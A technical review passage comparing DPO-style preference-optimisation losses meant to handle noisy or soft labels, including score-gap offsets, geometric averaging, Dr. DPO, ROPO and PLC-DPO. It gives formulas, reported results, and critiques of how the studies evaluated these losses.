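Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the labeller's scores for the chosen and rejected completions. The constant $\alpha$ is normally 1, and setting it to 0 gives plain DPO. A pair with a larger score gap needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. If the gap is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the offset lowers the required margin.

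With $\alpha = 1$, a pair with score gap $d$ starts training with a weight of $d/(1+d)$, compared with 1/2 under plain DPO. The effect on the four film reviews from the first section depends on how the reviews are scored. In their sentiment experiment, Amini and colleagues scored each text by its probability of being positive, and added 1 if the text was positive. On this scale, reviews A, B, C and D would score 1.98, 1.95, 0.40 and 0.05.

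| Pair | Score gap | Offset | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 1.93 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| B–C | 1.55 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| C–D | 0.35 | −1.05 | 0.26 |
| A–B | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.03 |

The offset mainly reduces the weight of the near tie, A–B, to almost nothing, while the clear pairs gain only a little weight. But positive texts get an extra point, so two reviews with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, on opposite sides of the boundary, have a score gap of 1.02. Their starting weight is 0.50, about 17 times that of A–B. The offset also can't correct a confident mistake. If B is sarcastic and the classifier wrongly prefers it to C, the offset raises that pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.61.

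Amini and colleagues tested the loss with off-the-shelf classifiers on two tasks. For sentiment, they adapted Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment, with two continuations per opening and datasets of 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs. For toxicity, they used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, and prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They trained with many values of $\beta$ and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both classifier score and KL divergence.

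| Task | Pairs | Share of these best runs that used the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5,000 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 7,500 | 66% |
| Sentiment | 10,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 8,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 9,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 10,000 | 57% |

With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity, while adding the offset cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, plain DPO did nearly as well. The offset therefore seems most useful when data is scarce, but its advantage mostly disappeared with 1,000 more pairs, so it may be partly due to chance. The classifiers that labelled the pairs apparently also scored the policies, so, as in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, the results don't show whether readers would agree with the scores.

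On the sentiment task, Amini and colleagues also tried using the score gap as the offset instead of its logarithm. This version beat plain DPO too, but to reach an average reward of 0.8 it needed a KL divergence of about 1, compared with about 0.4 for the logarithmic version. The gap is never negative, so using it as the offset can't give near ties less weight than plain DPO does. This suggests that some of the logarithmic version's advantage comes from giving near ties less weight.

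The evidence on human-scored data is weaker. Amini and colleagues trained a summarisation model on pairs that people had scored from 1 to 7. Because the scores are whole numbers, the smallest gap between the two scores in a pair is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so no pair has a negative offset and the closest pairs receive the plain DPO loss. At five sampling temperatures, with 100 prompts at each, GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to plain DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Only the 62% is clearly distinguishable from an even split.

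*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses a probability for each pair instead of a score gap. Where plain DPO has the policy's probability for the chosen completion, the study substitutes a geometric average of the probabilities of both completions, weighted by the soft label $q$:

$$\pi(y_w \mid x)^{q}\,\pi(y_l \mid x)^{1-q}$$

It swaps the exponents for the rejected completion and treats the reference model's probabilities in the same way. After taking logarithms, most of this cancels and the loss becomes

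$$-\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,m\big)$$

When the label is certain ($q = 1$), the loss reduces to plain DPO. When the label is a tie ($q = 0.5$), the loss is constant and its gradient is zero, whereas the ordinary soft-label loss pulls the margin towards 0.

The ordinary soft-label loss and geometric averaging give a pair the same weight, $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$, at a margin of 0, so they differ only once training is under way. For A–B, which has a soft label of 0.72, both weights start at 0.22. Under the ordinary loss, the weight falls to zero at a margin of 0.95 and to −0.16 at a margin of 2. Under geometric averaging, it is still 0.13 at a margin of 2. The soft label in geometric averaging therefore affects the size of the weight but does not set a margin at which the weight reaches zero.

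The study's labeller, Google's language model PaLM 2-L, was given both completions. The study converted the model's probabilities for the answers "(1)" and "(2)" into a soft label, averaging over both orders of the completions to reduce position bias. In popular preference datasets, most of these labels lay between 0.95 and 1, where soft and hard labels hardly differ. The study therefore made closer pairs from the datasets' preferred responses and PaLM 2-L's own. It also made a planning dataset, Plasma Plan, and a version of it that excluded pairs with labels of 0.8 or higher. The policy was a smaller PaLM model, and the table gives its win rates against PaLM 2-L's responses.

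| Dataset | Plain DPO | Ordinary soft-label loss | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, no confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric averaging beat plain DPO by about two points on every dataset. The ordinary soft-label loss did much worse than plain DPO where most labels were uncertain. PaLM 2-L was the labeller, judge and opponent, so its preferences affect every figure. No labels were deliberately flipped, so these comparisons test how well each loss uses the labeller's confidence rather than how well it handles wrong labels.

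The ordinary soft-label loss performed poorly even though its policy was, on average, the most accurate at predicting which of two plans the labeller preferred. Plain DPO was 94.0% accurate on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6% and 66.3% accurate on pairs that included responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The study's explanation for the poor performance is that a policy can reproduce a set of preferences accurately without giving a good response the highest probability, and the test took the most probable token at each step. In a toy problem with 100 actions, the policy trained with the ordinary soft-label loss gave its highest probability to a low-reward action because such actions were common in the training data.

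The choice of $\beta$ may also matter. A soft label fixes the ideal margin $m$, but the policy's odds change by a factor of $e^{m/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ would let the policy move further from its starting point with the same labels. Geometric averaging did best on Plasma Plan with $\beta$ at 0.3, compared with 0.1 for plain DPO, because multiplying by $2q-1$ already reduces the effective $\beta$.

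### Judging each pair by the policy's margin

A large negative margin means that the policy disagrees with the label. Plain DPO treats the policy as wrong and gives such pairs the most weight, while other losses allow for errors in the label.

Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", changes how the loss averages over pairs. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, define it as

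$$-\beta'\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\log\sigma(m)}{\beta'}\Big)\Big]$$

Dr. DPO adds a constant $\beta'$ that sets how much less weight the loss gives to pairs whose labels contradict the policy's ranking. An infinite $\beta'$ gives plain DPO. At the recommended value of 1, the exponential and the inner logarithm cancel, leaving $-\log\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)]$. This loss averages the probabilities $\sigma(m)$, which can't fall below 0, whereas plain DPO averages their logarithms, so one very low probability can dominate.

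Liang and colleagues' ROPO combines the two approaches. As *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives it, the loss is

$$\alpha\,\sigma(-m) - \gamma\log\sigma(m)$$

The second term is plain DPO, and the first is bounded between 0 and $\alpha$. Differentiating this loss gives a weight of $(\gamma + \alpha\sigma(m))\,\sigma(-m)$. The study prints a minus sign instead of the plus, which doesn't follow from its formula. The full method also filters out suspicious pairs during training.

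| Margin | Plain DPO | ROPO, α = γ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Dr. DPO also divides every weight in a batch by the same number, so only the ratios in its column matter. Under plain DPO, a pair with a margin of −2 has about seven times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2. Under ROPO with these settings, it has about four times the weight, and under Dr. DPO the two are equal. Pairs with a margin near 0 have the most influence in Dr. DPO, and pairs with a large negative margin have almost none.

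Dr. DPO can tolerate random flips without knowing the noise rate because $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ always add up to 1. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, the average that Dr. DPO maximises becomes

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)$$

This still rises with the margin for any noise rate $\varepsilon$ below one half. Flipped labels weaken the push towards the better completion but don't limit the margin, whereas under plain DPO they stop it from growing past 1.39 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The first term of ROPO has the same property.

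The disadvantage is that a correct label can also have a large negative margin, if the policy started with a bad behaviour or learned one. Dr. DPO's formula gives more weight to the pairs that already fit the policy best, which makes it closer to optimising for a best case, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against a worst case. This weighting helps if the labels that conflict with the policy are wrong.

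PLC-DPO goes further and can reverse a label. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, published it in August 2026. The method first trains with plain DPO for a short warm-up, 7% of the run by default. It then standardises each pair's margin by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their standard deviation. From the result, $z$, it calculates three weights that add up to 1. Apart from fixed starting weights, these are proportional to

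$$q_{\text{correct}} \propto e^{z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\text{flipped}} \propto e^{-z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\text{tied}} \propto e^{-|z|/1.15}$$

with the default settings. The weights then mix three losses:

$$q_{\text{correct}}\,\ell(m) + q_{\text{flipped}}\,\ell(-m) + q_{\text{tied}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first loss follows the label, the second reverses it, and the third pulls the margin towards 0. The method then blends the weighted mixture of these losses with plain DPO. The mixture's share of the total is larger, up to 85%, when one of the three weights clearly dominates, and is zero when all three are equal.

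If the starting weights are equal, a pair whose margin is one standard deviation above average gets a "correct" weight of 0.91, and a pair one standard deviation below average gets a "flipped" weight of 0.91. For a pair with an average margin, all three weights are one third, which gives the plain DPO loss. The "tied" weight is never the largest, and its measured averages were 4% to 10%.

Because PLC-DPO standardises the margins, it can treat a pair as probably flipped even when the policy agrees with the label. For example, if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 is one standard deviation below average, so PLC-DPO lowers its margin. PLC-DPO may therefore work partly by lowering the margins of weakly learned pairs, whether or not their labels are wrong.

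Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The full version had an average win rate of 59.0% against plain DPO on four benchmarks. The average fell to 57.6% without the tied loss and to 51.6% without the reversed loss, so reversing labels accounts for most of the gain. Removing both the warm-up and the blending with plain DPO lowered the average to 48.9%, slightly worse than plain DPO.

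### Results with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, with each loss. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the policy's margin agrees with the recorded preference. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 chose the policy's response over the dataset's preferred one.

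| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise rate. Its lead over plain DPO was 2.6 points without added flips and 3.6 points with 40% of the labels flipped, so most of the advantage existed without added noise. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the original labels already contained errors. That is plausible for this dataset, but a general improvement in training would produce the same pattern. With 40% flipped, Dr. DPO's accuracy was still more than 7 points lower than on the original labels.

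The win rates are harder to believe. Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, and by 3 in a repeat at a different sampling temperature, though random flips shouldn't make a policy better. Either the win rates vary considerably from run to run, or the flips restrained the policy in a way that happened to raise its win rate with GPT-4 as the judge. Accuracy is also an imperfect guide, because the loss that predicts preferences best can produce the worst responses, as it did in the Plasma Plan results.

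The same researchers used an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier as the reward for IMDb reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, plain DPO got much lower rewards, and lowering $\beta$ didn't restore them. Dr. DPO did better than plain DPO both with and without flips. Because the classifier defined the correct answer, as in the original DPO experiment, this test covers the random flips but not the classifier's own errors.

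Cho and colleagues ran a broader comparison, covering 57 combinations of up to three policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters, four datasets and up to seven benchmarks. They compared each method with plain DPO trained on the same data, so a score of 50% means no improvement.

| Loss | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% |
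| "rDPO" | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |

On average, PLC-DPO leads the next-best method, rDPO, by 5 points, but HH-Golden alone lifts rDPO's average. Without that dataset, PLC-DPO averages 55.6% and rDPO 47.1%, a lead of 8.5 points. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues regard as comparatively clean, PLC-DPO performed about as well as plain DPO.

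PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO was largest on HH-Golden, where few labels should be wrong because the preferred responses are higher-quality rewrites. Something about the loss other than label correction must have helped. All the methods used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of DPO's original default, unless one needed a different scale. Plain DPO might have performed better with a larger $\beta$, which would have kept the policy closer to the reference model.

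It isn't clear which method "rDPO" refers to. Cho and colleagues credit robust DPO to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues in their review of earlier work, but for the rDPO baseline they cite a paper by Park and colleagues that presents a different method, for separating length from quality. In a separate comparison on UltraFeedback with three smaller or equal-sized policies, rDPO fell below plain DPO in 14 of 21 results and conservative DPO in 18. If the baseline is Park and colleagues' method, the rDPO figures don't measure robust DPO's performance.

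The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that leads RewardBench 2 but is susceptible to several biases. Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade some responses from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. PLC-DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 61.4% with the reward model to 56.8% with Claude, where ROPO had 56.5%. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, it fell from 76.9% to 61.3%. PLC-DPO still beat plain DPO under both judges, but by about half as much. (Claude judged only the first 200 AlpacaEval prompts, so the comparison there isn't exact.)

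Cho and colleagues also flipped labels in the two cleaner datasets. The win rates, averaged over three benchmarks, are again relative to plain DPO trained on the same flipped data.

| Loss | Nectar: no flips | Nectar: 20% | Nectar: 30% | ORPO-mix: no flips | ORPO-mix: 20% | ORPO-mix: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 56.5% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 60.5% | 69.5% |
| ROPO | 25.9% | 56.5% | 69.3% | 50.3% | 62.0% | 68.7% |
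| Dr. DPO | 46.2% | 51.8% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.9% |
| "rDPO" | 48.3% | 44.4% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 40.2% | 41.5% |

PLC-DPO and ROPO had similarly large advantages when many labels were wrong. But ROPO did badly on Nectar when no labels were flipped, while PLC-DPO did not reduce performance there. For a developer who doesn't know the noise rate, this difference matters more than a few points at 30% noise.

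Plain DPO was getting worse too, so these rising win rates don't mean that noise improved the policies. One test used a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters and compared each method on the 80 Vicuna questions with a fixed opponent, plain DPO trained on unflipped data. With 30% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO still won 61.9% of comparisons and ROPO 56.9%, while Dr. DPO won 33.8%. But PLC-DPO had won 65.6% at 10% flips and 71.3% at 20%, so differences of several points on this set are probably due to chance. When Cho and colleagues retrained plain DPO with three random seeds, its Vicuna score against one fixed plain DPO run had a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

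### Results from other groups

The best available check on a method is how well it works when someone other than its inventors tests it. In such tests, conservative DPO has the most consistent record of doing worse than plain DPO. It had lower win rates in Wu and colleagues' tests and did worse in most of Cho and colleagues' comparisons. The gap was largest on Plasma Plan, where the soft labels varied from pair to pair. A plausible reason is that conservative DPO reduces the margins on correct labels as well as wrong ones.

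Wu and colleagues found that robust DPO was about 2 points more accurate than plain DPO and had a higher win rate when 40% of labels were flipped. Its win rate was lower than plain DPO's when no labels were flipped. The theory behind robust DPO predicts the improvement at high noise.

Dr. DPO gained much less in Cho and colleagues' tests than in the original paper. In Wu and colleagues' summarisation test without added flips, it raised the win rate from 46.7% to 71.3% at one sampling temperature. In Cho and colleagues' runs, its win rate against plain DPO averaged 50.3%, and it gained only 2 to 4 points with 30% of labels flipped. The models, data and $\beta$ all differed, and researchers may tune an older competing method less carefully than their own. Still, a developer shouldn't expect gains as large as those Wu and colleagues reported.

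ROPO's results vary with the data. On the pairs from the geometric-averaging study, which had no added label flips, it stayed within about 2 points of plain DPO in comparisons with PaLM 2-L. In Cho and colleagues' runs, it did well on UltraFeedback and on data with flipped labels but poorly on HH-Golden and Nectar. PLC-DPO's figures come from its inventors, and what happened with Dr. DPO is a reason to be cautious about them.

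### When the policy confirms its own mistakes

A loss that uses margins to find wrong labels works only if the policy has learned the right preference from other pairs. It often has when labels are flipped at random, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of pair. But if the classifier makes a systematic error, such as always scoring sarcastic praise as sincere, the policy learns to prefer sarcastic reviews and gets positive margins on the mislabelled pairs. PLC-DPO then classes those labels as correct. If a person had labelled a few sarcastic pairs correctly, the policy would get negative margins on them, and PLC-DPO might reverse the only correct labels for that kind of pair.

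The method can also amplify a small bias. If the policy leans towards long answers by the end of the warm-up, a correct label in favour of a short answer has a low margin, so the method may reverse it. The reversal strengthens the preference for length and lowers the margins on similar pairs. Dr. DPO has a milder version of this problem, because it can ignore a correct label but never reverses one.

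Cho and colleagues recognise this risk and take precautions against it. The warm-up and the blending with plain DPO delay the corrections, and the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction. The method also treats the three weights as constants during each update, so the policy can't lower its loss by changing them. But the next update recalculates the weights from the new margins, so a mistake can still reinforce itself over many updates.

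They then tested whether the method detects incorrect labels. After flipping 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback, they measured how often a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher "flipped" weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one. This happened 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average weight was 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on unflipped pairs. There were four times as many unflipped pairs, so they received about 62% of the total "flipped" weight. Some of their labels were probably wrong to begin with, but the method must also have given weight to reversing many correct ones.

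Detection was much worse when they flipped labels specifically on hard pairs:

| Hard-pair labels flipped | Pairs that PLC-DPO classed as flipped | Chance that a flipped pair ranks above an unflipped one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 29% |
| 10% | 35% | 37% |
| 20% | 44% | 49% |
| 30% | 50% | 59% |

When the researchers reversed 5% of the labels, the method classed about a quarter of all pairs as flipped, and the reversed pairs were less likely than the others to be among them. The total "flipped" weight does rise with the amount of corruption, as Cho and colleagues emphasise, but this doesn't show that the weight falls on the right pairs, and below 20% corruption it mostly fell on the wrong ones.

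On randomly flipped data, extending the plain DPO warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left detection unchanged at 73% and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. If early mistakes had been persisting through training, the longer warm-up should have improved detection, so this result is some evidence that they were not.

The Skywork reward model, used as an outside check, disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels on 8,000 held-out pairs. In 78% of comparisons, a pair on which it disagreed had a higher "flipped" weight than a pair on which it agreed. The reward model played no part in training, so the policy isn't just being checked against itself. But the same reward model also scored the main results. If it and the policy both favour long answers, they will agree about which labels look wrong, and the reward model will then give the policy higher scores for acting on that agreement.

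Random flips can't reveal this problem, because most of the remaining labels are still correct. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the policy and reference model share a systematic error. A more direct test would be to reverse the labels on every pair with some recognisable feature, such as sarcasm, and check whether the "flipped" weight rises on those pairs. People could also read a sample of the pairs whose labels the method reverses most strongly and judge whether the original or reversed label is right.
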